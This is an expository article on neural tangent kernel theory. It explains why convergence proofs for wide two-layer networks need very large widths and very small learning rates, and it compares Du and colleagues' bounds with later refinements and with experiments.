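# Learning rate, width and the limits of convergence guarantees for overparameterised neural networks

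## What do the convergence guarantees for wide networks promise?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The basic method, gradient descent, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the total error on the examples, called the training loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate, which the engineer chooses, sets the size of each move. Until about 2018, theorists had no general proof that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero, even for a network with one hidden layer of neurons. Since then, they have proved this for very wide networks, which have very many neurons in each hidden layer, trained with a very small learning rate.

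Convergence is hard to prove because the loss is not convex. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any point where the gradient is zero is a lowest point. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, note that the loss of a network with one hidden layer is convex in the output weights but not in the hidden weights. Gradient descent may therefore stop at a point that is far from the best one.

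In practice it rarely does, even when the training labels are random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a random one and left the learning rate and other settings unchanged. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons still reached 99.34% training accuracy. Its accuracy on new images was 10.61%, which is about chance, compared with about 50% when it was trained on the true labels. A larger convolutional network fitted the random labels perfectly, and another reached 95.20% training accuracy with random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor.

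Most discussion of this experiment concerns generalisation, the accuracy of a network on new data. On the classical account, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out, a class of models simple enough to generalise should have shown a high training error on random labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak. The convergence theorems address a different puzzle raised by the experiment, which is about optimisation. Gradient descent reaches the minimum of the training loss even though the loss is not convex and random labels have no pattern for the training to exploit.

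Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input coordinates. But Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that the existence of good weights does not imply that gradient descent will find them from a random start. Having many more weights than the minimum may help, though. A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples exactly, as the 512-neuron network does with 1,209,866 weights for 50,000 images. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, describe a hypothesis about such networks. With many spare parameters, the weight settings that fit the data perfectly form a continuous surface that passes close to almost any random starting point, so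 gradient descent has only a short way to go. They call this picture conjectural and give an easy counterexample in which the output depends on only a few of the weights, so the others do not help, however many there are. The conditions under which the hypothesis holds are better understood where the network behaves almost like a linear model.

### The linearised model and its errors

Take the two-layer network that Du and colleagues study:

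f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x), with r running from 1 to m.

Here x is the input, wᵣ holds the hidden weights of neuron r, aᵣ is that neuron's output weight, and m is the width, the number of hidden neurons. The activation function σ makes the network non-linear. Du and colleagues use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the square loss is

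L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent updates the trained weights w by the rule w(k+1) = w(k) − η∇L(w(k)), where L is the loss, η is the learning rate and k counts the steps. As η goes to zero, the weights follow a smooth path given by dw/dt = −∇L, called gradient flow. Gradient flow is easier to analyse, but a theorem about it gives no usable value of η.

The linearised model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights, taken at the initial weights w(0):

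f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w(0)) + ∇f(x; w(0)) · (w − w(0)).

The linearised model is linear in the weights but still non-linear in the input. The entries of the gradient ∇f(x; w(0)) are features of x. The random initialisation fixes these features, and training only chooses their coefficients.

The errors of this model obey a very simple rule. Collect the n predictions in a vector u and the labels in a vector y, and write e = u − y for the errors. Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the network's output on example i, taken at the initial weights. The chain rule gives ∇L = Jᵀe, so one step changes the weights by −ηJᵀe(k). The model is linear, so its predictions change by J times that amount. The labels stay put, and therefore

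e(k+1) = e(k) − ηJJᵀe(k) = (I − ηH) e(k), where H = JJᵀ.

After k steps of gradient descent the errors are (I − ηH)ᵏ e(0), and after time t of gradient flow they are exp(−Ht) e(0). The n × n matrix H is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the network's predictions on those examples, which measures how much a step that corrects the prediction on j also shifts the prediction on i.

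The real network differs only in that its kernel H(t) changes with the weights during training. Under gradient flow, its errors still satisfy de/dt = −H(t)e exactly. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) show in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, stays above some c > 0 throughout training, the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−2ct), even though the kernel changes. The argument does not use convexity. The remaining step is to prove that λ_min stays above c, and the usual way to ensure this is to make the network very wide.

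### Why the learning rate has a ceiling

With steps of finite size, a floor is not enough to guarantee convergence. The simplest case is a single weight w with loss ½hw², whose minimum is at zero. The gradient is hw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The weight converges to the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means η must be positive and below 2/h.

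Suppose h = 10, so the limit on the learning rate is 0.2. A learning rate of 0.05 halves the error at every step, and 0.1 removes it in one step. At 0.15 the error is multiplied by −0.5 at each step, so the weight jumps past the minimum each time but still gets closer to it. At 0.25 the error is multiplied by −1.5 and grows without bound. The number h is the second derivative of the loss. For a loss with many weights, the counterpart of h is the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, and the stability threshold is 2 divided by the sharpness.

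The recursion for the errors consists of n copies of this example, one for each eigenvector of H. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, while the smallest, λ_min, determines how long the last of the error takes to disappear. If λ_max is much larger than λ_min, training is slow even at the best learning rate, because a step small enough for the steepest direction hardly reduces the error in the flattest. For the linearised model with this loss, the sharpness equals λ_max. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, use the slightly stricter limit 2/(λ_min + λ_max), at which the error shrinks by the same factor in the steepest and flattest directions.

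### From infinite width to a stated width

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the tangent kernel. Their paper, *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studies fully connected networks of any depth as the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity. It proves that the kernel at initialisation, which for a finite network depends on the random draw of the weights, converges to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. If the activation function is smooth, the kernel stays at that limit during training by gradient flow over any fixed stretch of time. The paper also proves that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere, if the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation function is not a polynomial. The infinitely wide network therefore follows the linear rule, and its training loss falls towards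 zero.

A wide network can fit its data while its kernel stays nearly constant because many small weight changes add up. In the two-layer case, each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m, which vanishes as m grows. Each of the m neurons contributes to the output with a factor 1/√m, and the effects of their shifts reinforce one another, so the total change in the output is of order m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1.

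No real network is infinitely wide, and a limit theorem gives no width at which its conclusion begins to hold. A finite-width guarantee closes that gap by naming four quantities: a sufficient width, a learning rate, a rate of convergence and a probability of success. The theorem of Du and colleagues is a good specimen. They train the hidden weights of the two-layer ReLU network and fix each output weight at +1 or −1 at random. The inputs have length 1, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded. Let λ_min now be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, which these conditions make positive, and let δ be the failure probability one is willing to accept. Then, if

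- the width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ_min⁴δ³), and
- the learning rate η is at most a constant times λ_min/n²,

gradient descent satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights,

‖e(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ_min/2)ᵏ ‖e(0)‖² at every step k.

At a small learning rate, a linearised model with the limiting kernel would multiply its squared error by at most about 1 − 2ηλ_min per step. The rate guaranteed by the theorem is four times slower, which leaves room for the real network's kernel to differ from its limit and to drift. The required width does not depend on the target loss. Du and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis by Li and Liang, in which the width had to grow as the target loss shrank, so no finite width guaranteed zero loss. They also contrast their result with that of Jacot and colleagues, noting that their own covers only two layers but holds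 for unlimited training time and for the non-smooth ReLU.

The theorem assumes nothing about the labels except that they are bounded, so it applies to random labels as well as true ones. It therefore explains the optimisation half of the puzzle for networks that meet its conditions. For the same reason, it cannot explain why a network trained on true labels does well on new images.

### Two ways to write the same network

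The guarantees are hard to compare with practice unless we account for the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. Theorists mostly use the neural tangent parameterisation, in which every weight starts with variance 1 and the factor stands outside. Practitioners mostly use the standard parameterisation, which omits the factor and instead starts the weights with a smaller variance, one over the number of inputs to the layer. Both produce outputs with the same distribution at the start, but they train differently because the factor also scales the gradients. Golikov and colleagues analyse the case of one hidden layer and a single input coordinate. The table gives their orders of magnitude, together with the learning rates from Lee and colleagues.

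| | Neural tangent parameterisation | Standard parameterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣx) | f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣx) |
| Initial variance of the output weights | 1 | 1/m |
| Initial variance of the hidden weights | 1 | 1 |
| Output weights: initial size, then early change under gradient flow | 1, then 1/√m | 1/√m, then 1 |
| Hidden weights: initial size, then early change under gradient flow | 1, then 1/√m | 1, then 1/√m |
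| Tangent kernel at the start, as m grows | Approaches a fixed limit | Grows in proportion to m |
| Learning rate that keeps a very wide network close to linear | A constant η₀ | η₀/m |

The last two rows are related. In the standard parameterisation, λ_max grows with the width m, so the learning rate ceiling 2/λ_max falls as 1/m, and a fixed learning rate eventually becomes too large as the network widens. Lee and colleagues recover the linear behaviour with a learning rate of η₀/m, and they conclude that it comes from the width and not from the parameterisation used in the theory. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) give the same conversion in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*. Jacot and colleagues, for example, use a learning rate of 1.0 in their experiments, which they liken to a rate of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100.

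The standard form is harder to analyse. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) observe in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that existing finite-width analyses of it often still rely on the weights staying close to their initial values.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Any network resembles its linearised model for the first few steps of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) use the term lazy training only for the less expected case in which the optimisation paths of the network and its linearised model stay close until training stops. The tangent kernel then hardly changes, and the network keeps using the features set by its random initial weights. In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden-layer activations change substantially during training, and so does the kernel.

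Lazy training occurs in networks small enough to build. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 CIFAR-10 images, at a learning rate of 0.01, and the loss curves of the network and its linearised model agreed closely on training and test images. A wide convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer also tracked its linearised model on the full training set. The gap shrank as they added width and grew as they added data, so a width that is enough for a few hundred examples may be too small for many thousands.

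According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), how an infinitely wide network trains depends on the relationship between the initial scale of its weights, the learning rate and the width. Such a network can still learn features if the initial scale and learning rate are set suitably, as in the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which adjusts both layer by layer.

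## Why does the proof need so much width?

The width n⁶/(λ_min⁴δ³) in the theorem of Du and colleagues comes from a short argument about how far each neuron can move during training. The gradient-flow version of the argument is enough to derive this width. The same width suffices for gradient descent with finite steps, where an induction over the steps replaces the calculus. The setting is the two-layer ReLU network described above, with output weights fixed at +1 or −1 and hidden weights that start as standard Gaussian vectors. H∞ is the infinite-width kernel, λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue, and e = u − y is the vector of errors.

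### A kernel that counts neurons

A ReLU neuron is active on an input x if w_r · x ≥ 0, and otherwise it outputs zero. The gradient of the network's output with respect to w_r is a_r x/√m if the neuron is active on x, and zero if it is not. To get the tangent kernel, take the inner product of these gradients for two examples and sum over the neurons. The factors a_r² all equal 1, which leaves

H_ij(t) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × (the share of the m neurons that are active on both xᵢ and xⱼ at time t).

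As before, the predictions obey du/dt = H(t)(y − u) exactly, at any width.

The hidden weights affect this equation only through the activation pattern, which records which neurons are active on which examples. A neuron's weights can change in size or direction without changing the kernel H, as long as the neuron does not switch on or off for any training example. How far H moves from its starting value therefore depends on how many of these switches occur.

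### The smallest eigenvalue at the start

At initialisation the neurons are independent random vectors, so each entry of H(0) is an average of m independent terms. As m grows, this average approaches the corresponding entry of H∞, which has the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs in place of the share of neurons that are. For two inputs at an angle θ, that probability is (π − θ)/(2π).

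With only two examples, H∞ has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and cos θ × (π − θ)/(2π) in both off-diagonal entries, where θ is the angle between the inputs. For angles up to a right angle, λ_min is the difference between these two values. If the inputs are perpendicular, λ_min is 1/2. If they are 0.1 radians apart, or about six degrees, it is 0.018. As the angle shrinks further, λ_min falls roughly as θ/(2π), and it must reach zero when the inputs coincide because no network can give two different labels to the same input.

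Du and colleagues prove that λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For each of the n inputs xᵢ, let φᵢ(w) equal xᵢ where w · xᵢ ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. H∞ is the matrix of inner products between these n functions, averaged over random w, so it has a zero eigenvalue only if some weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼφⱼ, with weights not all zero, vanishes. Each φᵢ jumps by xᵢ as w crosses the plane w · xᵢ = 0 and is constant on either side of it. If no two inputs are parallel, the n planes are all different, so some point on the i-th plane lies on none of the others. Crossing the plane there changes the weighted sum by αᵢxᵢ. A sum that vanishes everywhere cannot jump, so every αᵢ must be zero, and H∞ therefore has no zero eigenvalue.

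This argument doesn't show how large λ_min is, and the required width is inversely proportional to its fourth power. In the two-example case, reducing the angle between the inputs from a right angle to 0.1 radians multiplies the required width by more than half a million. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, bound λ_min for a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers train. Their upper bound is proportional to the distance between the two closest inputs. For n points drawn uniformly from a sphere in fixed dimension d, λ_min lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), apart from logarithmic factors.

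The upper bound also applies to the kernel of Du and colleagues, because training the output layer as well can only raise the smallest eigenvalue. In three dimensions λ_min is at most about 1/n, so the factor 1/λ_min⁴ raises the required width from n⁶ to at least n¹⁰. But once d grows at least as fast as log n, λ_min stops shrinking with n, up to logarithmic factors.

A finite network's initial kernel, H(0), also has to be close enough to H∞. Du and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, to every entry of H(0). A width of order (n²/λ_min²) log(n/δ) keeps the total deviation below λ_min/4, so the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ_min. This requirement grows much more slowly with n than the proof's overall n⁶ requirement. Nearly all of the width is needed to keep the kernel close to H(0) during training.

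### How few neurons may switch

Suppose that no neuron's weight vector moves further than a distance R from its starting point. Since xᵢ has length 1, w_r · xᵢ changes by at most R, so neuron r can switch between active and inactive on example i only if w_r(0) · xᵢ is between −R and R. This initial value is a standard Gaussian variable, so the probability that it falls in that range is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Because the condition involves only the initial weights, the bound covers every position the weights might reach within distance R, even though the position they reach in training depends on the initial weights.

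An entry H_ij changes only through neurons whose activation switches on or off for example i or example j, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Du and colleagues sum this bound over all n² entries to bound the expected total change by 4n²R/√(2π). They then apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The total change is therefore at most 4n²R/(√(2π)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

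The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot fall by more than the spectral norm of the change, which for a symmetric change is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. That norm is no larger than the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The smallest eigenvalue of H therefore stays above λ_min/2 if the total change is below λ_min/4, which holds for

R = cδλ_min/n², with c about 0.16.

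This distance is very small. The diagonal entries of H∞ are all 1/2, so λ_min is at most 1/2. Even with λ_min = 1/2, 100 examples and a failure probability of 0.1, R is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, while a neuron's initial weight vector has a length of about √d. On any one example, the expected share of neurons that can switch is less than one in a million.

### How far the neurons travel

Now suppose instead that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ_min/2 up to time t. The exponential decay described above then follows from

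d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀHe ≤ −λ_min‖e‖²,

which gives ‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ_min t)‖e(0)‖². This is the convergence rate in the theorem, and it does not depend on the width.

The same decay limits how far each neuron can go. Every example pulls on a neuron with a force proportional to its own error, and the factor 1/√m in the network scales down each pull. The speed of the neuron is at most

‖dw_r/dt‖ ≤ (1/√m) Σᵢ |eᵢ| ≤ √(n/m) ‖e‖.

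The error, and with it the speed limit, shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ_min t/2). Adding up the distance over all time gives a finite total:

‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ R′ = 2√n ‖e(0)‖/(√m λ_min).

Du and colleagues omit the factor 2 from this bound, an error that Golikov and colleagues correct in their account of the proof. The correction changes no power of n. The important term is √m, because the distance travelled falls as 1/√m while the permitted distance R does not depend on the width. The distance travelled is therefore always less than R in a wide enough network.

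Both bounds assume that all of the error lies in the direction the network learns most slowly, which is not true on real data. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, but the guaranteed curve, which depends on λ_min, was almost flat. They also found that, outside the top few eigenvectors of the kernel, the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, so the slow directions contained very little of what the network had to learn. They attribute this to similar inputs having similar labels.

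For the linearised model, Golikov and colleagues give the squared distance that all the weights together travel as e(0)ᵀH(0)⁻¹e(0). For two inputs 0.1 radians apart, with the kernel H∞ and initial predictions of zero, this is about 2 if both labels are 1 and about 109 if the labels are 1 and −1. The theorem only requires the labels to be bounded, so it has to allow for the second case, which random labels can easily produce.

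The formula contains no factor of m, provided H(0) is near its limit. Widening the network therefore does not reduce the total distance the weights move, but spreads it over more neurons, so each one moves less.

### Why convergence and small movement come together

The two halves of the argument depend on each other, so neither proves anything about training on its own. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero if the neurons stay within a distance R of their initial weights, and the neurons stay within a distance R′ if the eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero.

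The width condition R′ < R removes the circularity. Suppose some neuron eventually reaches distance R from its start, and let t₀ be the first time this happens. Up to t₀ every neuron stays within R, so the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ_min/2. The error therefore decays exponentially up to t₀, and no neuron moves further than R′. Since R′ < R, no neuron can be at distance R at t₀, which contradicts the choice of t₀. The neurons therefore stay within R′ for all time, and the loss converges to zero.

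This step is easy to gloss over. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote a version of the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. An early version of the work assumed the bound on movement. The final version derives it, and Zhu reports that the informal continuity argument had to become an explicit argument about a first exit time, like the one above.

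The proof therefore depends on neurons moving only a small distance. If a neuron moved further than R, the bound on switches would no longer hold, and neither would the lower bound on the eigenvalue or the guarantee of decay. The network might still reach zero loss, but this proof would not show why. The proof also covers only networks whose features barely change, because a neuron's gradient features change only when it switches.

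The dependence also arises outside ReLU networks. Misiakiewicz and Montanari sketch a version for any model that depends smoothly on its weights. Let J be the matrix of gradients at the start, let L be an upper bound on how much J changes per unit of distance in the weights, and let D be the distance from the starting weights to the nearest weights at which the linearised model fits the data exactly. If L × D is at most a quarter of the smallest singular value of J, which is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of H(0), then the real model has a zero-loss solution close to the linearised model's. This condition again requires that the gradients hardly change over the distance the weights need to travel. For a ReLU network, J jumps whenever a neuron switches, so no finite L exists, and Du and colleagues count switches instead.

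### Where the sixth power comes from

It remains to write out R′ < R. Squaring both sides and solving for m gives

m > (4/c²) × n⁵‖e(0)‖²/(λ_min⁴δ²).

The initial error also depends on n. The labels are bounded and the random initial outputs have variance of order 1, so the expected value of ‖e(0)‖² is of order n. A second use of Markov's inequality bounds ‖e(0)‖² by a constant times n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives the width requirement of order n⁶/(λ_min⁴δ³).

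| Step in the proof | Bound | Factor in the required width |
|---|---|---|
| How far a neuron may move | R of order δλ_min/n² | n⁴/(λ_min²δ²) |
| How hard n examples can pull on one neuron | Speed at most √(n/m) ‖e‖ | n |
| How long the pull lasts | A time of order 1/λ_min | 1/λ_min² |
| How large the error is at the start | ‖e(0)‖² of order n/δ | n/δ |

The first row accounts for most of the required width, and much of that comes from the choice of inequalities. Du and colleagues used only the simplest ones to keep the proof clean, and they expected a sharper analysis to need less width. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, keep the structure of the proof and identify the steps that require more width than necessary.

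One loose step is bounding the change in H by the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. If every entry changes by the same amount ε, this sum is n²ε, but the Frobenius norm, which also bounds the spectral norm, is only nε. The two bounds are equal only if at most one entry changes. Using the Frobenius norm raises the distance the weights are permitted to move from order 1/n² to order 1/n. Since the required width grows with the inverse square of that distance, this removes a factor of n². The Frobenius norm can still overestimate the spectral norm, since the two are equal only for matrices of rank one.

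Markov's inequality accounts for the powers of 1/δ. It uses only the mean, so to be 99% sure of their bound, Du and colleagues must allow for 100 times as much change in the kernel as they expect. The required width grows with the square of this allowance, so it rises by a factor of 10,000, and the bound on the initial error adds another factor of 100. But the neurons are independent at the start, so when there are many of them, the share close enough to switch is very unlikely to be far above its mean. Song and Yang exploit this independence with Bernstein's inequality, and a power of log(n/δ) replaces the powers of 1/δ. With both repairs, the required width is of order n⁴/λ_min⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

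The speed limit is also loose, because it allows for all n examples pulling a neuron in the same direction, which happens only if the inputs nearly line up. If the inputs point in many different directions, the pulls partly cancel, and Song and Yang use this to lower the required width further for such data. The factor n from the initial error is harder to remove, because the squares of n labels of ordinary size add up to order n.

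Better inequalities still leave the required width far above practical sizes. Even at n⁴, a million examples would require 10²⁴ neurons, before accounting for λ_min. Golikov and colleagues note that networks built for ImageNet, which has about a million images, are barely wider than 10⁴.

Zhu gives explicit widths for a network with the activation function tanh. Because tanh is smooth, there are no switches to count, but the proof still needs a width of order n⁴/λ_min⁴ to limit the drift of the kernel. For 16 examples in 8 dimensions, with a failure probability of 0.01, the required width is between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons, depending on the inputs. For 32 examples in 16 dimensions, it is between 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. In the 16-example case, a width of about 2 × 10⁸ is enough to put the kernel close to its limit at the start of training. The proof needs a width about 10⁷ times larger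 to guarantee that the kernel stays close to its limit in the worst case.

### Movement in an experiment

Du and colleagues also measured how far neurons move in practice. They drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, gave each one a random Gaussian label, and trained networks of several widths by gradient descent for 100 epochs with a fixed learning rate. They recorded the training loss, the share of the m × n activation states that had changed since initialisation, and the largest distance any neuron had moved from its starting point.

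As the proof predicts, a smaller share of the activation states flipped in wider networks, and the furthest-moving neuron stayed closer to its start. The loss also fell faster, which the theorem does not predict, since its rate is the same at every sufficient width. Du and colleagues suggest that this happens because the kernel of a wider network is more stable, so its smallest eigenvalue stays larger.

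The experiment supports the proof's mechanism much more than its width requirement. For n = 1,000, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, and no computer could train a network with that many neurons, so every network in the experiment was far narrower than the theorem requires. The data also suited the theory, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, which keeps λ_min near 1/4. Real datasets often contain close neighbours that push λ_min towards zero. Within those limits, the activation patterns became more stable as width increased, even at widths far below those for which the proof can guarantee it.

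## Can more width buy a larger learning rate?

The theorem of Du and colleagues limits the learning rate as well as the width. It requires η to be at most a constant times λ_min/n², which is less than one millionth for 1,000 examples. Extra width keeps the kernel steadier, but in the neural tangent parameterisation it does not let the network tolerate larger steps. As the width grows, the largest stable learning rate settles at 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel H∞. The theorem's bound is usually far lower than 2/λ_max because of the way the proof estimates the effect of a finite step.

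### The proof with finite steps

Gradient descent moves in jumps, so the errors no longer obey a differential equation, and Du and colleagues use an induction instead. They assume that the promised rate has held up to step k,

‖e(j)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ_min/2)ʲ ‖e(0)‖² for every j ≤ k,

and prove that it also holds at step k + 1.

The assumption first gives a bound on how far a neuron has moved. One step moves it by η times its gradient, which is at most η√(n/m)‖e(j)‖. The assumption makes ‖e(j)‖ shrink geometrically, and the sum of ‖e(j)‖ over all steps is at most 4‖e(0)‖/(ηλ_min). The total distance is therefore at most

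η√(n/m) × 4‖e(0)‖/(ηλ_min) = 4√n ‖e(0)‖/(√m λ_min).

The learning rate cancels out of the bound on how far each neuron moves, because smaller steps move a neuron less each time but the error takes proportionally more steps to disappear. The bound is twice the one for gradient flow and depends on n, m and λ_min in the same way. Training more slowly therefore does not reduce the width that the proof requires.

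The rest of the induction follows the predictions through one step. For each example, Du and colleagues separate the neurons that cannot switch on that example while they stay within the distance R of their starting weights from the neurons that might. If no neuron could switch, the step would change the predictions by exactly −ηHe. The few neurons that might switch add an error, which the earlier count of switches keeps small. Expanding the square then gives

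‖e(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ_min + ηp + η²n²) ‖e(k)‖²,

where p, of order n²R/δ, collects the errors from possible switches.

The term ηλ_min is the step's progress, and η²n² bounds the squared length of the jump in the predictions. The η²n² term has no counterpart in gradient flow, where the jumps are infinitely small.

To complete the induction, the bracket must be at most 1 − ηλ_min/2. Taking R of order δλ_min/n² brings p below λ_min/4, and η cancels from that comparison too. What remains is η²n² ≤ ηλ_min/4, or

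η ≤ λ_min/(4n²).

The theorem's width condition therefore keeps the neurons within R, so that the kernel hardly changes, while its learning rate condition keeps the resulting, almost linear recursion stable.

### How the bound compares with the true limit

In the linear recursion, each step multiplies the squared error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

(1 − ηλ)² = 1 − 2ηλ + η²λ².

The term 2ηλ is the progress in that direction, and η²λ² is the amount by which the finite step size reduces it. At the ceiling of 2/λ_max, the two terms cancel in the steepest direction.

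Du and colleagues compare the most error a step can add with the least it can remove, although the first occurs in the steepest direction and the second in the flattest. They also use a factor of n² for the added error, which is larger than it can be. The diagonal entries of H∞ are all 1/2, so its nonnegative eigenvalues sum to n/2. This means λ_max is at most n/2, and its square at most n²/4.

Wu, Du and Ward (2019), in *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network*, avoid both losses by keeping the kernel in the quadratic term. They prove convergence for the same network, at the same width of order n⁶/(λ_min⁴δ³), with a learning rate of order 1/λ_max. Reaching a training loss of ε takes on the order of (λ_max/λ_min) log(1/ε) steps, up to further logarithmic factors. The earlier theorem had n²/λ_min² in place of λ_max/λ_min. Wu, Xie and colleagues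 (2021) note in *AdaLoss* that this limit on the learning rate does not depend on the number of parameters.

Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of any depth if the activation function is smoother than the ReLU. Their theorem covers every learning rate η₀ below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which they call the critical learning rate. Below that value, the error shrinks most slowly in the flattest direction, and the linear recursion multiplies the error by at most 1 − η₀λ_min per step.

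The proof allows for losing one third of this progress to the gap between the initial kernel and its limit and another third to the kernel's drift during training, which leaves a factor of 1 − η₀λ_min/3 per step. To keep the drift's share to one third, the width must be at least (18K³R₀/λ_min²)², where R₀ bounds the initial error and K does not depend on the width. Again, η₀ cancels from the width condition.

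The linear recursion still converges for learning rates between 2/(λ_min + λ_max) and 2/λ_max, but the steepest direction becomes the slowest to converge. The recursion diverges above 2/λ_max, although a real network can behave differently because its kernel can change.

One published bound on the learning rate does contain a factor that grows with width. Gulcu (2019), in *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks*, uses a general theorem about least-squares problems from earlier work. Suppose that the singular values of the gradient matrix J stay between α and β near the starting weights, and that J changes by at most q per unit of distance. Gradient descent then converges if

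η ≤ (1/(2β²)) × min(1, α²/(q‖e(0)‖)).

For a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and output weights of ±1/√m, α and β do not depend on the width, while q falls as 1/√m. The last factor therefore grows with width until it reaches 1. But the theorem also requires the singular values to stay above α within a distance 4‖e(0)‖/α of the initial weights. If they start at 2α, the usual way to guarantee this is to make q × 4‖e(0)‖/α at most α. Then α²/(q‖e(0)‖) is at least 4, so the factor is 1 at any width that meets this condition. More width does not raise the limit above 1/(2β²), and β² is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of the kernel.

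Extra width can help a network tolerate a learning rate that starts too high. Users rarely know λ_max, so Wu and colleagues propose a method that divides the learning rate by a number b and, at each step, adds to b² an amount proportional to the length of the error vector. If the first steps are too large, the loss may rise by a bounded amount, but b keeps growing until the learning rate drops below a constant times 1/λ_max, unless the loss becomes small first. The method converges for any positive choice of its settings if the network is wide enough, and the required width includes an extra term that grows with the fourth power of the initial setting of η. Steady convergence is guaranteed only once the learning rate has fallen below the limit.

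### A thousand random inputs

Du and colleagues ran their experiment on 1,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and for such data the kernel is easy to estimate. Two of these inputs typically have an inner product ρ of about 0.03 in size. The exact kernel entry for a pair, ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π), is close to ρ/4 when ρ is small. Since the diagonal entries are 1/2, this gives

H∞ ≈ ¼I + ¼XXᵀ,

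where the rows of X are the inputs. For a square random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are spread between about 0 and 4. So λ_min is about 0.25 and λ_max about 1.25. These values, and the comparison below, are an estimate that does not appear in any of the papers, and it drops the constants and the factors of δ from the theorem.

| | Theorem of Du and colleagues | Linear recursion with kernel H∞ |
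|---|---|---|
| Largest learning rate | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 |
| Steps to cut the squared error to 1% | About 150 million | 6, at a learning rate of 1.33 |
| Width | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | Infinite |

The theorem's learning rate, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, is about six million times smaller than the true limit. At that rate, the experiment's 100 epochs would have reduced the loss by less than 0.01%, even in the steepest direction. The loss fell visibly, so Du and colleagues must have used a far larger learning rate than their theorem covers.

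Random inputs are a favourable case for the learning rate as well as for the width, because λ_max stays small. Suppose instead that every pair of inputs has an inner product of 0.5, which is more like a set of images that share a background. Each off-diagonal entry of H∞ is then 1/6, and λ_max is about n/6. For 1,000 examples this is 167, so the limit on the learning rate falls from 1.6 to 0.012. Doubling the number of examples would halve the limit, because every new example adds to the direction that the inputs share, but doubling the width would not change it.

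### Learning rates in different units

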